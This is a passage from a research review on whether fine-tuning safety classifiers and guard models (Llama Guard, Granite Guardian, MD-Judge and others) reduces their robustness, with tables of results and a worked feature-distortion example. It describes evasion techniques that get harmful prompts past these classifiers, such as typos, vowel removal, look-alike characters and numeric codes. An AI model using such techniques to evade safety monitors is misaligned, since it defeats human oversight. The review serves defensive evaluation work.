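Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both trained from Llama-3.1-8B, although Fetterman calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base model of Foundation-Sec. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik et al., 2025) reports that Cisco continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B on a large collection of cybersecurity text, then trained the result to follow instructions and match human preferences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Any difference in robustness between the two could therefore come from Cisco's training reducing it or Meta's increasing it.

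Foundation-Sec was also trained differently from a typical safety classifier. Fetterman writes for Cisco that the model learned about cybersecurity in general and had no explicit training in PowerShell classification. Weerawardhena and colleagues relied on continued pretraining for security knowledge and avoided teaching the model new facts afterwards. Fetterman suggests that the model learned to associate certain commands with malice because they appear together in its training text, but did not measure how often they do. A model trained only on scripts labelled malicious or benign might learn the same association more strongly, or it might learn from the labels to ignore it.

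General benchmarks gave little sign of the problem with capital letters. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that Foundation-Sec came within 3 points of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in mathematics and coding and beat it by 2 points on an instruction-following test.

### Typos and disguised keywords in ordinary requests

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and two versions of a prompted general model on ordinary English requests, using 100 plainly unsafe prompts from an existing test suite and 100 safe ones. Software identified the keywords in each prompt and put one typo in each keyword, choosing any inserted or replacement letter from the neighbouring keys. Each prompt had five versions, one for each of four kinds of typo and one that mixed all four. The researchers also counted how many unsafe prompts got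 past a model in at least one version.

The comparison closest to the question is between MD-Judge, a guard model built on Mistral 7B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 with MD-Judge's prompt.

| Change to the prompt | MD-Judge misses | Mistral misses | MD-Judge false alarms | Mistral false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Typos, average of the five kinds | 25% | 15% | 0% | Under 1% |
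| Worst typo for each prompt | 47% | 36% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Keywords without vowels | 50% | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Keywords split in two | 20% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Spaces between letters | 34% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Look-alike characters | 23% | 6% | 13% | 58% |
| Letters as numeric codes | 100% | 52% | 0% | 59% |
| Indirect rewording | 39% | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |

MD-Judge and Mistral performed almost equally on clean prompts, but MD-Judge missed more than Mistral with every kind of typo. With the worst typo for each prompt, MD-Judge missed 47% and Mistral missed 36%. Both models were tested on the same 100 prompts, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many prompts only one of them missed, which Bassani and Sanchez do not report. The difference would be 3.3 standard errors if MD-Judge missed everything that Mistral missed plus 11 more, and 1.2 if they never missed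 the same prompt. Two separate samples of 100 prompts would give about 1.6, which is weak evidence. Similar models usually fail on many of the same prompts, so the true figure is probably higher than that.

Both models labelled nearly all the misspelled safe prompts correctly, so false alarms don't account for the difference on typos. Their thresholds may still differ. A model that wrongly flags 2% of safe prompts would flag none in a sample of 100 about one time in eight, and the safe prompts may have been too easy to show which model flags more readily.

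When the researchers put spaces between the letters of each keyword, MD-Judge instead missed fewer unsafe prompts than Mistral (34% versus 40%), and neither model raised false alarms. With full stops between the letters, MD-Judge missed 28% and Mistral 30%. Both differences are smaller than one standard error, so they don't show that fine-tuning helped, but they do count against the idea that it makes a classifier worse at handling every change of form. The models also performed similarly on indirectly reworded prompts, which Bassani and Sanchez wrote by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

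With look-alike characters, MD-Judge missed 23% of the unsafe prompts and Mistral missed 6%. But Mistral also flagged 58% of the safe prompts, compared with 13% for MD-Judge. The fine-tuned MD-Judge was therefore better at telling safe from unsafe, with a balanced accuracy of 82% compared with Mistral's 68%. With numeric codes, MD-Judge labelled every prompt safe. Mistral's lower miss rate there does not reflect any understanding of the requests, because it flagged 59% of the safe prompts and only 48% of the unsafe ones.

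The conclusion also depends on how Mistral is prompted. Without MD-Judge's prompt, Mistral missed 13% of the clean unsafe prompts, an average of 25% with typos, and 50% with the worst typo. MD-Judge improves on those results by 10 points on clean text but by almost nothing on typos, which is a missing gain. It does worse on typos than Mistral with MD-Judge's prompt, which would be an absolute loss. A developer who tested Mistral only without MD-Judge's prompt would conclude that fine-tuning had done no harm.

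*SALAD-Bench* (2024), which introduced MD-Judge, describes trials with several starting models and the choice of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version without instruction tuning. Comparing MD-Judge with Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 therefore mixes the effect of safety training with the effect of Mistral AI's instruction tuning, which MD-Judge never had. Instruction tuning could have made the chat model better at interpreting misspelled requests or at applying a policy given in the prompt.

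MD-Judge was also tested on a different task from the one it was trained for. Its model card, *MD-Judge for Salad-Bench*, describes a judge of question-and-answer pairs, but Bassani and Sanchez gave it only user prompts. Its 3% miss rate on clean prompts suggests that it could classify those without answers, but answers may have helped it classify misspelled questions. *SALAD-Bench* reports that MD-Judge's training data included public collections of conversations and questions altered by several jailbreak methods, but this did not prevent the errors on typos.

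### Granite Guardian and the cost of catching everything

Four versions of IBM's Granite Guardian were the most robust models by miss rate. They missed 0% to 5% of unsafe prompts with the worst typo for each prompt, and 0% to 7% with the worst disguise of the keywords. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard model in the study, missed 20% with the typos and 32% with the disguised keywords.

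Much of this apparent robustness came with false alarms on safe prompts. The Granite Guardian models flagged 1% to 3% of safe prompts in their clean form, but 19% to 62% when one letter in each keyword was wrong, 41% to 91% when the vowels were missing, and 92% to 99% with look-alike characters. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that these models learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe whatever the request. A service that used the smallest of the 3.0 models would block most users who got one letter wrong in every keyword, including those with harmless questions.

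That explanation fits the results for look-alike characters well, but not every other result. When the researchers put spaces between letters, the two eight-billion-weight versions missed at most 1% of the unsafe prompts and flagged at most 1% of the safe ones. The models must have recovered enough of the words to tell the requests apart. But they labeled every Morse code message safe, so they missed all the unsafe ones. The same model can evidently classify prompts accurately after one kind of change, tend to flag them after another and miss every unsafe one after a third.

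Granite Guardian's results don't show how fine-tuning changed its base model, because Bassani and Sanchez did not test the Granite models from which IBM built it. They also warn that their unsafe prompts are few and blatant, so failure on them is informative, but success does not guarantee that a model will handle subtler requests.

### Comparisons with an exact parent

The base model behind Oblakov and colleagues' guard model missed most harmful requests when prompted, so it had little robustness to lose. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that safety fine-tuning barely changed how often adaptive rewriting got harmful text past three models. The rate went from 92.2% to 89.1% for the first model, from 91.2% to 91.4% for the second, and from 90.6% to 92.5% for the third. They did not measure false alarms.

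*PromptSleuth* (2025) does not show whether fine-tuning made a classifier less robust, because it reports only the fine-tuned model's results on altered prompts. The researchers started with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million weights, which missed 177 malicious prompts in their dataset and raised no false alarms. After further fine-tuning on that dataset, it made no errors on it. They then altered the content of malicious prompts while keeping the structure of the task, and the tuned model missed 85 out of 100. If the original model missed more than 85 of the same prompts, the extra training helped. The original model was also already a safety classifier, so the study does not compare a safety classifier with a general-purpose base model.

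The cleanest comparison involves a change of language. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 650,000 English examples from 36 hate speech datasets to produce HIPPO. They gave both models the same prompts and cleaned up small variations in Qwen's answers, such as an extra full stop, so these would not count as errors. Across 17 English tasks, Qwen's average score was 50.4 and HIPPO's was 70.3. For most tasks the score was macro-F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and gives each class equal weight. HIPPO scored lower than Qwen on three of the English tasks, two of which asked whether an offensive message was aimed at a target.

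HIPPO did worse than its parent at classification in other languages and on HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences that each isolate one feature of hateful or harmless language. Comparing HIPPO with its exact parent on the same prompts shows an absolute loss, which neither Fetterman nor Bassani and Sanchez could show. HIPPO labelled harmless sentences almost perfectly in every language, so its errors were mainly missed hate speech. Its results were worst in Arabic and Hindi. Slurs were especially hard, as one would expect, because they differ between languages.

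These tests don't isolate the effect of translation, because the texts in other languages also came from different datasets. They provide even less evidence about typos. But they show that fine-tuning can raise a model's scores on the language of its training data and lower them on languages that the parent model handled better.

The amount of training made a difference. Edman and colleagues trained another version on only 1,000 examples from each dataset to avoid overfitting to English. It roughly matched the parent at classification in other languages and generally did better on HateCheck. Its training set had at most 36,000 examples, within the range Alderete and colleagues gave for widely used open guard models. A typical guard dataset may therefore be too small to cause this kind of loss, although most guard models aren't trained on data from 36 sources.

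## Does training on one dataset narrow the range of prompts a classifier judges reliably?

Safety classifiers often do much worse on prompts from a source that was not in their training data, even when the prompts contain no typos or odd formatting. Experiments that hold back a whole dataset from training show that narrow learning is enough to cause this. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning removed an ability the base model already had, because most of these studies never tested the base model. Some of the worst failures also come from using a classifier for a task it was not built for.

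### Ten guard models on public and newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, with 800 unsafe (mostly jailbreaks) and 500 safe. The other 145 were new, and a model should refuse 135 of them and allow 10. Many of the new prompts present a dubious request as company business or academic research and contain no openly harmful words.

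All nine models with a published breakdown were less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Accuracy fell most for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, by 57.2 percentage points, or 63% of its accuracy on the public prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall in points | Unsafe caught, public | Unsafe caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
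| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
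| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

The falls in accuracy are misleading for models that rarely flag anything. About 38% of the public prompts are safe, but only 7% of the new ones are, so a model that labelled everything safe would lose about 32 points of accuracy without getting any worse. The last two columns avoid this problem by counting only unsafe prompts. They are derived from Young's overall figures, and they are ranges because a model may have got any number of the ten new safe prompts right.

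By this count, most of Llama Guard 3 8B's drop disappears, because it caught roughly a fifth of the unsafe prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which Young says generalises best, caught about half in each. But the three models that did best on the public prompts caught far fewer of the new ones, and Qwen3Guard fell from about 90% to about a third.

Young's labels make some of these misses debatable. Annotators agreed closely, but the examples of prompts to refuse include one in which a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A guard model policy that covers weapons, violence and self-harm does not obviously prohibit that request. The models missed 87% of the 28 prompts framed as company business, and some of those misses may be correct under the models' own policies.

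Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% when Young tested it with seven templates for the instructions around each prompt, including those of other guard models. A classifier can evidently tolerate changes to the template and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of request.

### Contamination or narrow learning?

Young suggests that the models may have done well on the public prompts because those prompts were in their training data, a problem known as contamination. This is plausible, since developers often build training sets from public collections. For example, the training data listed in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* includes a jailbreak collection that Young used for testing. However, Young did not test that detector and acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

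The models may instead have learned what unsafe prompts look like in a few collections, without memorising particular prompts. Young's comparison can't separate these explanations, because the new prompts also differ from the public ones in style, topic and arguably the definition of harm. A better test of contamination would use new prompts of the same kind as the public ones. If a model did well on those and badly on the business requests, memorisation could not be the main explanation.

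Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a similar experiment with linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts in all. On new prompts from the datasets they had trained on, the probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.997. Fomin then retrained the probe repeatedly, each time leaving out one whole dataset and testing on it, and the pooled ROC-AUC fell to 0.912. This drop is good evidence that the probes learned narrowly from their training datasets.

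The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had not trained on that source, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Fomin attributes the drop to datasets having recognisable styles. A separate probe could tell which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, and eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising that a prompt came from one of those was enough to label it. However, the drop was also large on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

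Other probes have transferred better. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained only on the WildGuardMix dataset did "relatively well" on three datasets with different styles and rules. So training on one dataset doesn't always produce a narrow classifier. How well a classifier transfers probably depends on how varied its training data is and how much the test data differs from it.

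Fomin's result shows that narrow learning can produce a large drop without contamination, but it does not rule out contamination in Young's models. Narrow learning and contamination may both have contributed to Qwen3Guard's drop. In either case, developers should test on data from a source not used in training.

### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger drop. They compared their own small detector with several existing ones, including Protect AI's, which has 184 million weights. They measured F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. Protect AI's detector scored a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark. Neves and colleagues present this as evidence of memorisation, because the 50 prompts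 overlap with public data.

But the two sets test different tasks. Protect AI built the detector to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to make a language model do something its operator did not intend. According to its model card, the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The unsafe half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests for harmful content, such as a defamatory article, with no injected instructions. "No injection" is the right answer to those prompts, even though it counts as a miss on the benchmark.

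Two other tests show the same pattern. Fomin found that Protect AI's detector caught 0% of harmful requests, and *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.6 out of 100 for the same detector on another set of harmful requests. The detector was never meant to flag such requests, so the three near-zero results are good evidence of a change of task but provide almost no information about memorisation.

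The F1 of zero also depends on the threshold. It cannot be the best F1 over all thresholds, as Neves and colleagues describe it, because half of the 200 prompts are unsafe and flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.600, so it ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones slightly more often than chance. Neves and colleagues' own detector reached an F1 of 0.714, which is not much better than flagging everything, and it raised false alarms on about half of the safe prompts.

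A result closer to the detector's own task provides better evidence of narrowness. According to its model card, the detector caught 99.7% of injections in 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. But in Fomin's collection it caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are hidden in emails, documents or other material that a model processes. The detector performed poorly on this new data, although its developers may have been targeting more direct injections.

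### When a platform defines harm differently

A classifier can also fail because the definition of harm changes. Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, forbids things that most chatbot policies allow. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Roblox employees, describes a test of 2,872 prompts with replies, labelled by policy experts. Of these, 892 break a Roblox rule, including rules on profanity, political figures and sending users to other platforms.

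| Model | F1 on Roblox's test |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard 8B | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% |

Four of the five existing guard models scored below the roughly 47% that flagging every item would achieve, so they must have missed most of the violations. The three rules mentioned above account for only 198 of the 892 violations, so new categories alone don't explain the low scores. Roblox may also set stricter limits within familiar categories, such as romantic content. If so, a guard model could interpret a reply correctly and still give a label that Roblox counts as wrong.

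Nandwana and colleagues also built the winning model. They generated much of its training data from a policy document that defined the safety categories, so the model had a large advantage on a test of Roblox's rules. It did not win on every test. On OpenAI's moderation test, for example, it scored 70.3% and Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4%.

When Nandwana and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on public safety datasets alone, it scored 20.3% on the Roblox test instead of 79.6%. The model had evidently not learned Roblox's rules from the public data. We can't tell whether that training also made it worse at applying them, because Nandwana and colleagues do not report its score before any fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, which shows that a general model can do fairly well without safety fine-tuning of this kind, but GPT-4o is not the base model for any of these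 classifiers.

A classifier trained on a single policy can fail completely under others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes image classifiers that were each trained on one of five policies. One of the classifiers trained on the first policy labelled every image safe and scored 0% under the other four.

### Fine-tuning a finished classifier again

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning on ordinary data affects finished guard models. They used LoRA to train three guard models for three passes over 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords to decide whether it had refused, complied or done neither.

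| Model | Refused, before / after | Complied, before / after | Neither, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% / 15% | 5% / 10% | 90% / 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% / 5% | 0% / 5% | 65% / 90% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy a guard model's safety alignment. But they measured refusal, which is an odd measure for a classifier, whose job is to output a label. Before the extra training, when Llama Guard was presumably working normally, 90% of its answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance. The scoring doesn't measure how often any of the models would have labelled a prompt correctly.

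The researchers also measured how well each model's activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their score divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. WildGuard's score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while its refusals fell from 35% to 5%, so it seems to have kept the information it needed. Because Alpaca teaches a model to answer instructions, WildGuard more likely refused less because it lost its output format than because it lost safety information. Llama Guard's score fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests a partial loss of safety information, but its refusals increased.

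Granite Guardian's results are harder to interpret. Its separation score fell from 0.68 to exactly 0.00, and the distance between the two averages and the similarity of its activations to the original ones also fell to exactly 0.00. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a complete loss of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, but a numerical fault that turned all the activations into zeros would give the same values and also produce meaningless output. Until someone rules that out, we can't say whether the model lost its safety knowledge, its output format or its ability to run properly.

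Young saw a milder version of the format problem in guard models as released by their developers. Nemotron Safety 8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Scoring the label words directly, or training a probe on the activations, would help distinguish this failure from a real loss of classification ability.

### Comparisons that include a base model

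Young, Neves and colleagues, and Nandwana and colleagues all found classifiers that did badly on new data. None of them tested the classifiers' base models on the same prompts, so their results don't show that fine-tuning narrowed the range of prompts the classifiers judge reliably. Hossain and colleagues compared each model with its parent, but the parent was already a classifier and the new training had nothing to do with safety.

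Fomin's tests come closer, because they include both Llama Guard and a prompted Llama-3.1-8B. If Fomin used Llama Guard 3, the two models share a base model.

| Kind of prompt | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect injections | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 15.2% | 31.8% |
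| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard did better on the harmful requests it was built to catch and much worse on jailbreaks, as we would expect if safety training had narrowed it. The small difference in false alarms is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. But the two models had different tasks. Llama Guard applies a policy about harmful content, while Fomin prompted the other model to look for attacks. Across four versions of that prompt, the prompted model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with more false alarms at the high end.

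Minko and colleagues compared a safety classifier with the model it was trained from, GLiNER2, a small general-purpose model that sorts text into whatever categories the user names. After safety training, the average F1 on five safety tests rose from 66.6 to 76.9, with improvements on four of them. But accuracy fell from 86% to 74% at judging whether film reviews were positive, and from 70% to 59% at sorting banking questions by topic. These are clear losses, but on tasks unrelated to safety. HIPPO, the hate speech classifier that got worse in other languages, is the better example of a loss on the task a classifier was trained for.

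Further training can also widen a classifier's range. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several forms, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Average F1 rose by 45 points over the original guard model on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, and fell by only 0.35 on eight standard tests. Two of the three new scores were about 65, close to what a classifier would get by flagging everything on a balanced test, so false alarm rates would make the gain easier to judge. But the nearly unchanged results on the standard tests show that fine-tuning on a small dataset need not remove abilities the classifier already had.

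## Why can fine-tuning damage abilities that the training data never tests?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to do well on the training examples, without checking how it does on other inputs. If no training example contains a typo, a change that makes the classifier worse at reading typos doesn't increase the training loss. Training could still leave that ability intact, but often it doesn't. The best-known explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's internal features more for some inputs than for others, so one classification head no longer works well for both groups. A rival explanation is that the classifier learns to rely on a few giveaway words. Most of the direct evidence for mismatched features comes from image models, and work on language models only partly supports the idea.

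### Features that no longer match

A classification head works from the network's features, the numbers in its final hidden state. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the head on a frozen network. The comparison used image classifiers and ten tests with images unlike the training images, such as photographs after training on sketches, or satellite pictures of Africa and Europe after training on pictures of North America.

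| Training method | Average accuracy, same source as training | Average accuracy, different source |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than training only the head on familiar images, but about 7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. It did worse on eight of the ten tests. The two exceptions used images that other researchers had collected to closely resemble the training data. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 to over a million images, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

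Kumar and colleagues call the cause feature distortion. Full fine-tuning trains the head and the network beneath it together. The head starts with random values, so its early errors are large, and the network's features change to reduce them. The features change most for inputs that resemble the training examples. By the end, the head fits the changed features and gives wrong scores to inputs whose features changed less. Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens in a two-layer linear network when the pretrained features are good and the test inputs vary in ways that the training inputs do not.

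### A worked example with two spellings

A tiny safety classifier shows how this works. Let x1 be evidence of harm in normal spelling and x2 the same evidence in altered spelling. The classifier's score is

v(b1·x1 + b2·x2)

where b1 and b2 come from the base model and v is the new head. The correct score is x1 + x2. Pretraining has left b1 = b2 = 1, so the base model treats both spellings alike, and the head starts at v = 0. Every training text uses normal spelling, so x2 is always 0.

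With x1 = 1 and the squared-error loss ½(1 − v·b1)², training in very small steps (gradient flow) changes the weights at these rates:

dv/dt = b1(1 − v·b1)

db1/dt = v(1 − v·b1)

db2/dt = 0

The weight b2 never changes, because it multiplies an input that is always zero. Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b1 gives the same quantity, so v² and b1² grow equally fast. Their difference therefore keeps its starting value:

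b1² − v² = 1

Training ends when normal spelling gets the right score, which means v·b1 = 1. Substituting b1 = 1/v gives 1/v² − v² = 1, so v = 0.786 and b1 = 1.272. Altered spelling gets v·b2 = 0.786 instead of 1.

The shortfall matters most for borderline texts. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a text contains evidence of strength 0.6. The classifier flags it in normal spelling, but in altered spelling the text scores 0.47 and is not flagged. Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 and is closest to 1 at the end. Kumar and colleagues checked this in real networks by using the unfamiliar images to choose the best stopping point and learning rate. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone.

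In this example, the base model's knowledge of altered spelling is intact, since b2 is still 1, but the head now requires a stronger signal. Foundation-Sec may have had a related problem, since its Layer 12 heads still responded to rewritten malicious scripts but later computation reversed the signal.

Real inputs overlap more than those in the example. A prompt with typos also contains correctly spelled words, so training will change some of its features too. Kumar and colleagues measured how far features moved on a set of animal pictures and found an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Features moved less for unfamiliar images, as they predicted, but only by 11%, whereas in the example b2 does not move at all. The example therefore shows how damage can arise but can't be used to estimate its size in a language model.

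### Why training the head first helps

If we freeze b1 and b2 and train only v, v ends at 1 and both spellings get the correct score. The training error is then zero, and so is every rate of change, so the weights stay where they are when we unfreeze them all. This is the idea behind head-first training, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning). It had the best average on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and moved the features of the animal pictures about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

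The example makes head-first training look better than it can be in practice, because its base model has perfect features. When the features are imperfect, some training error remains after the first stage, and the second stage changes the features to remove it.

A classifier that generates its verdict, such as Llama Guard, has no random head, so a good prompt may put it close to the right answer before training. If v starts at 0.9 in the example, altered spelling ends at 0.954. Feature distortion should therefore harm these classifiers less than ones with a new head. Researchers could test this by training both kinds from the same base model.

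LoRA alone does not remove the problem. In the example, LoRA adds c·a1 to b1 and c·a2 to b2, where c starts at zero and a1 and a2 start at random values. Training adjusts c and a1 but never a2, because x2 is always zero. Once c moves away from zero, b2 changes by c times the random starting value of a2.

| Training | v | b1 | b2 | Score, normal spelling | Score, altered spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
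| All weights, from v = 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head first, then all weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA and head, a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 0.781 | 1.281 | 1.271 | 1 | 0.99 |
| LoRA and head, a1 = 1, a2 = −1 | 0.781 | 1.281 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.57 |

LoRA does almost no harm with a lucky start, but more harm than full fine-tuning with an unlucky one. If a1 and a2 start at 0.1 in size instead of 1, altered spelling gets at least 0.989 either way, because the head then does nearly all the learning. So the protection comes from keeping the change to the features small, which a low rank does not guarantee.

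Tomihari and Sato (2024) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, LoRA training closely approximates full fine-tuning, except that it multiplies the part due to feature changes by a constant. The constant is the rank times the variance of LoRA's random starting values.

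Tomihari and Sato also tested head-first training on text, using the language model RoBERTa. Head-first training changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning and did better on text from other sources. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA moved the features by an average distance of 10.6, compared with 4.6 when the head was trained first. They attribute part of the benefit to the size of the head's weights, which grew about 26-fold on one dataset and 40-fold on RTE during the first stage. With a large head, a small change in the features produces a large change in the score, so the features need to move less.

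A large head can also make a classifier overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 points with head-first training and 53 with ordinary fine-tuning. Rescaling the scores afterwards reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. An operator who uses the scores as probabilities would need to rescale them first.

### Shortcut learning

Suppose nearly every unsafe prompt in a training set contains one of fifty words, and hardly any safe prompt does. A classifier can get most of the labels right just by detecting those words, which is called shortcut learning. Once it does, its errors are small, so it learns little from the rest of each prompt. A typo in one of the fifty words can then hide an unsafe request, and a harmless sentence that contains one of them can raise a false alarm. In the earlier experiment, RoBERTa kept most of its lead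 over chance after researchers deleted every noun, which shows how well a model can perform using such cues.

Training only a head on a frozen base model helps separate shortcut learning from feature distortion. The base model's features don't change, so they can't be distorted, but the head can still learn a shortcut by putting most of its weight on features that respond to the giveaway words. If a frozen-base classifier and a fully tuned one learn from the same clean examples and both fail on typos, distortion is not the main cause. Fomin's probes left Llama's weights unchanged and still did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on, which feature distortion cannot explain.

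Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts of toxicity classifiers that most affect their decisions. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 50,000 examples from either Jigsaw, which contains comments by Wikipedia users, or ToxiGen, which contains machine-written statements about minority groups. Then they switched off the attention heads one at a time. In the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw, switching off a single head lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%. The equivalent drop for BERT was 5 points. In the models trained on ToxiGen, switching off the most important head lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

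The ToxiGen and Jigsaw models started from the same pretrained weights, so the training data must have determined how concentrated the decision became. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that individual words predict the label better in Jigsaw, which fits shortcut learning. But they did not compare the classifiers with their base models or identify the words that the dominant attention head responds to.

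Their other main result is weaker evidence than it first appears. They ran an optimised attack, using the classifiers' gradients to search for word substitutions that changed the verdict. On the texts where the search succeeded, accuracy was close to zero by construction. Switching off the dominant attention head raised the Jigsaw RoBERTa's accuracy on those texts to about 71%. But only 583 of the 7,400 comments they attacked were toxic, and the search succeeded on 2,415, so at least three quarters of the successes were harmless comments. Switching off a component that detects toxicity makes a classifier flag fewer comments, which corrects false alarms without improving how well it interprets the text. On a test set that was 90% toxic, switching off two attention heads lowered the same classifier's accuracy by 37 points.

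The pattern was different again in Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with eight billion weights. Its most important attention head for clean ToxiGen text accounted for 4 points. None of the ten heads that mattered most for clean text was among the ten that contributed most to the attack's success. So we can't assume that a guard model built on a large language model depends heavily on one component, as some classifiers do.

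### Robustness that peaks during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked image models throughout fine-tuning. They measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's accuracy on standard images predicts. In pretrained models, it rose early, peaked partway through, and then fell. When training converged, these models had none left on ImageNetV2, a newer version of a standard photograph test, but kept some on two other tests, one of artistic renditions and one of objects in unusual positions. Models that started from random weights never had a significant amount.

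As the extra robustness disappeared, accuracy rose on both ordinary and shifted images, but it rose less on shifted images than expected from the usual trend. The best model still lost a distinctive ability. At its peak, it had correctly labelled 10% of the images that every fully trained comparison model got wrong.

Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve the extra robustness by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay. In one network, accuracy on the original task fell from 69% to 39% without replay and only to 63% with it. Effective robustness was no better with replay, so a model can evidently keep most of its accuracy on its old task without staying unusually robust on its new one.

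Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found much larger losses with ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark they describe in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. They fine-tuned a model on one of eight variants of the ImageNet photograph collection, such as sketches, cartoons and blurred pictures, and tested it on the other seven. They repeated this for each variant and averaged the change in accuracy. The table gives results for one network design with four kinds of pretraining.

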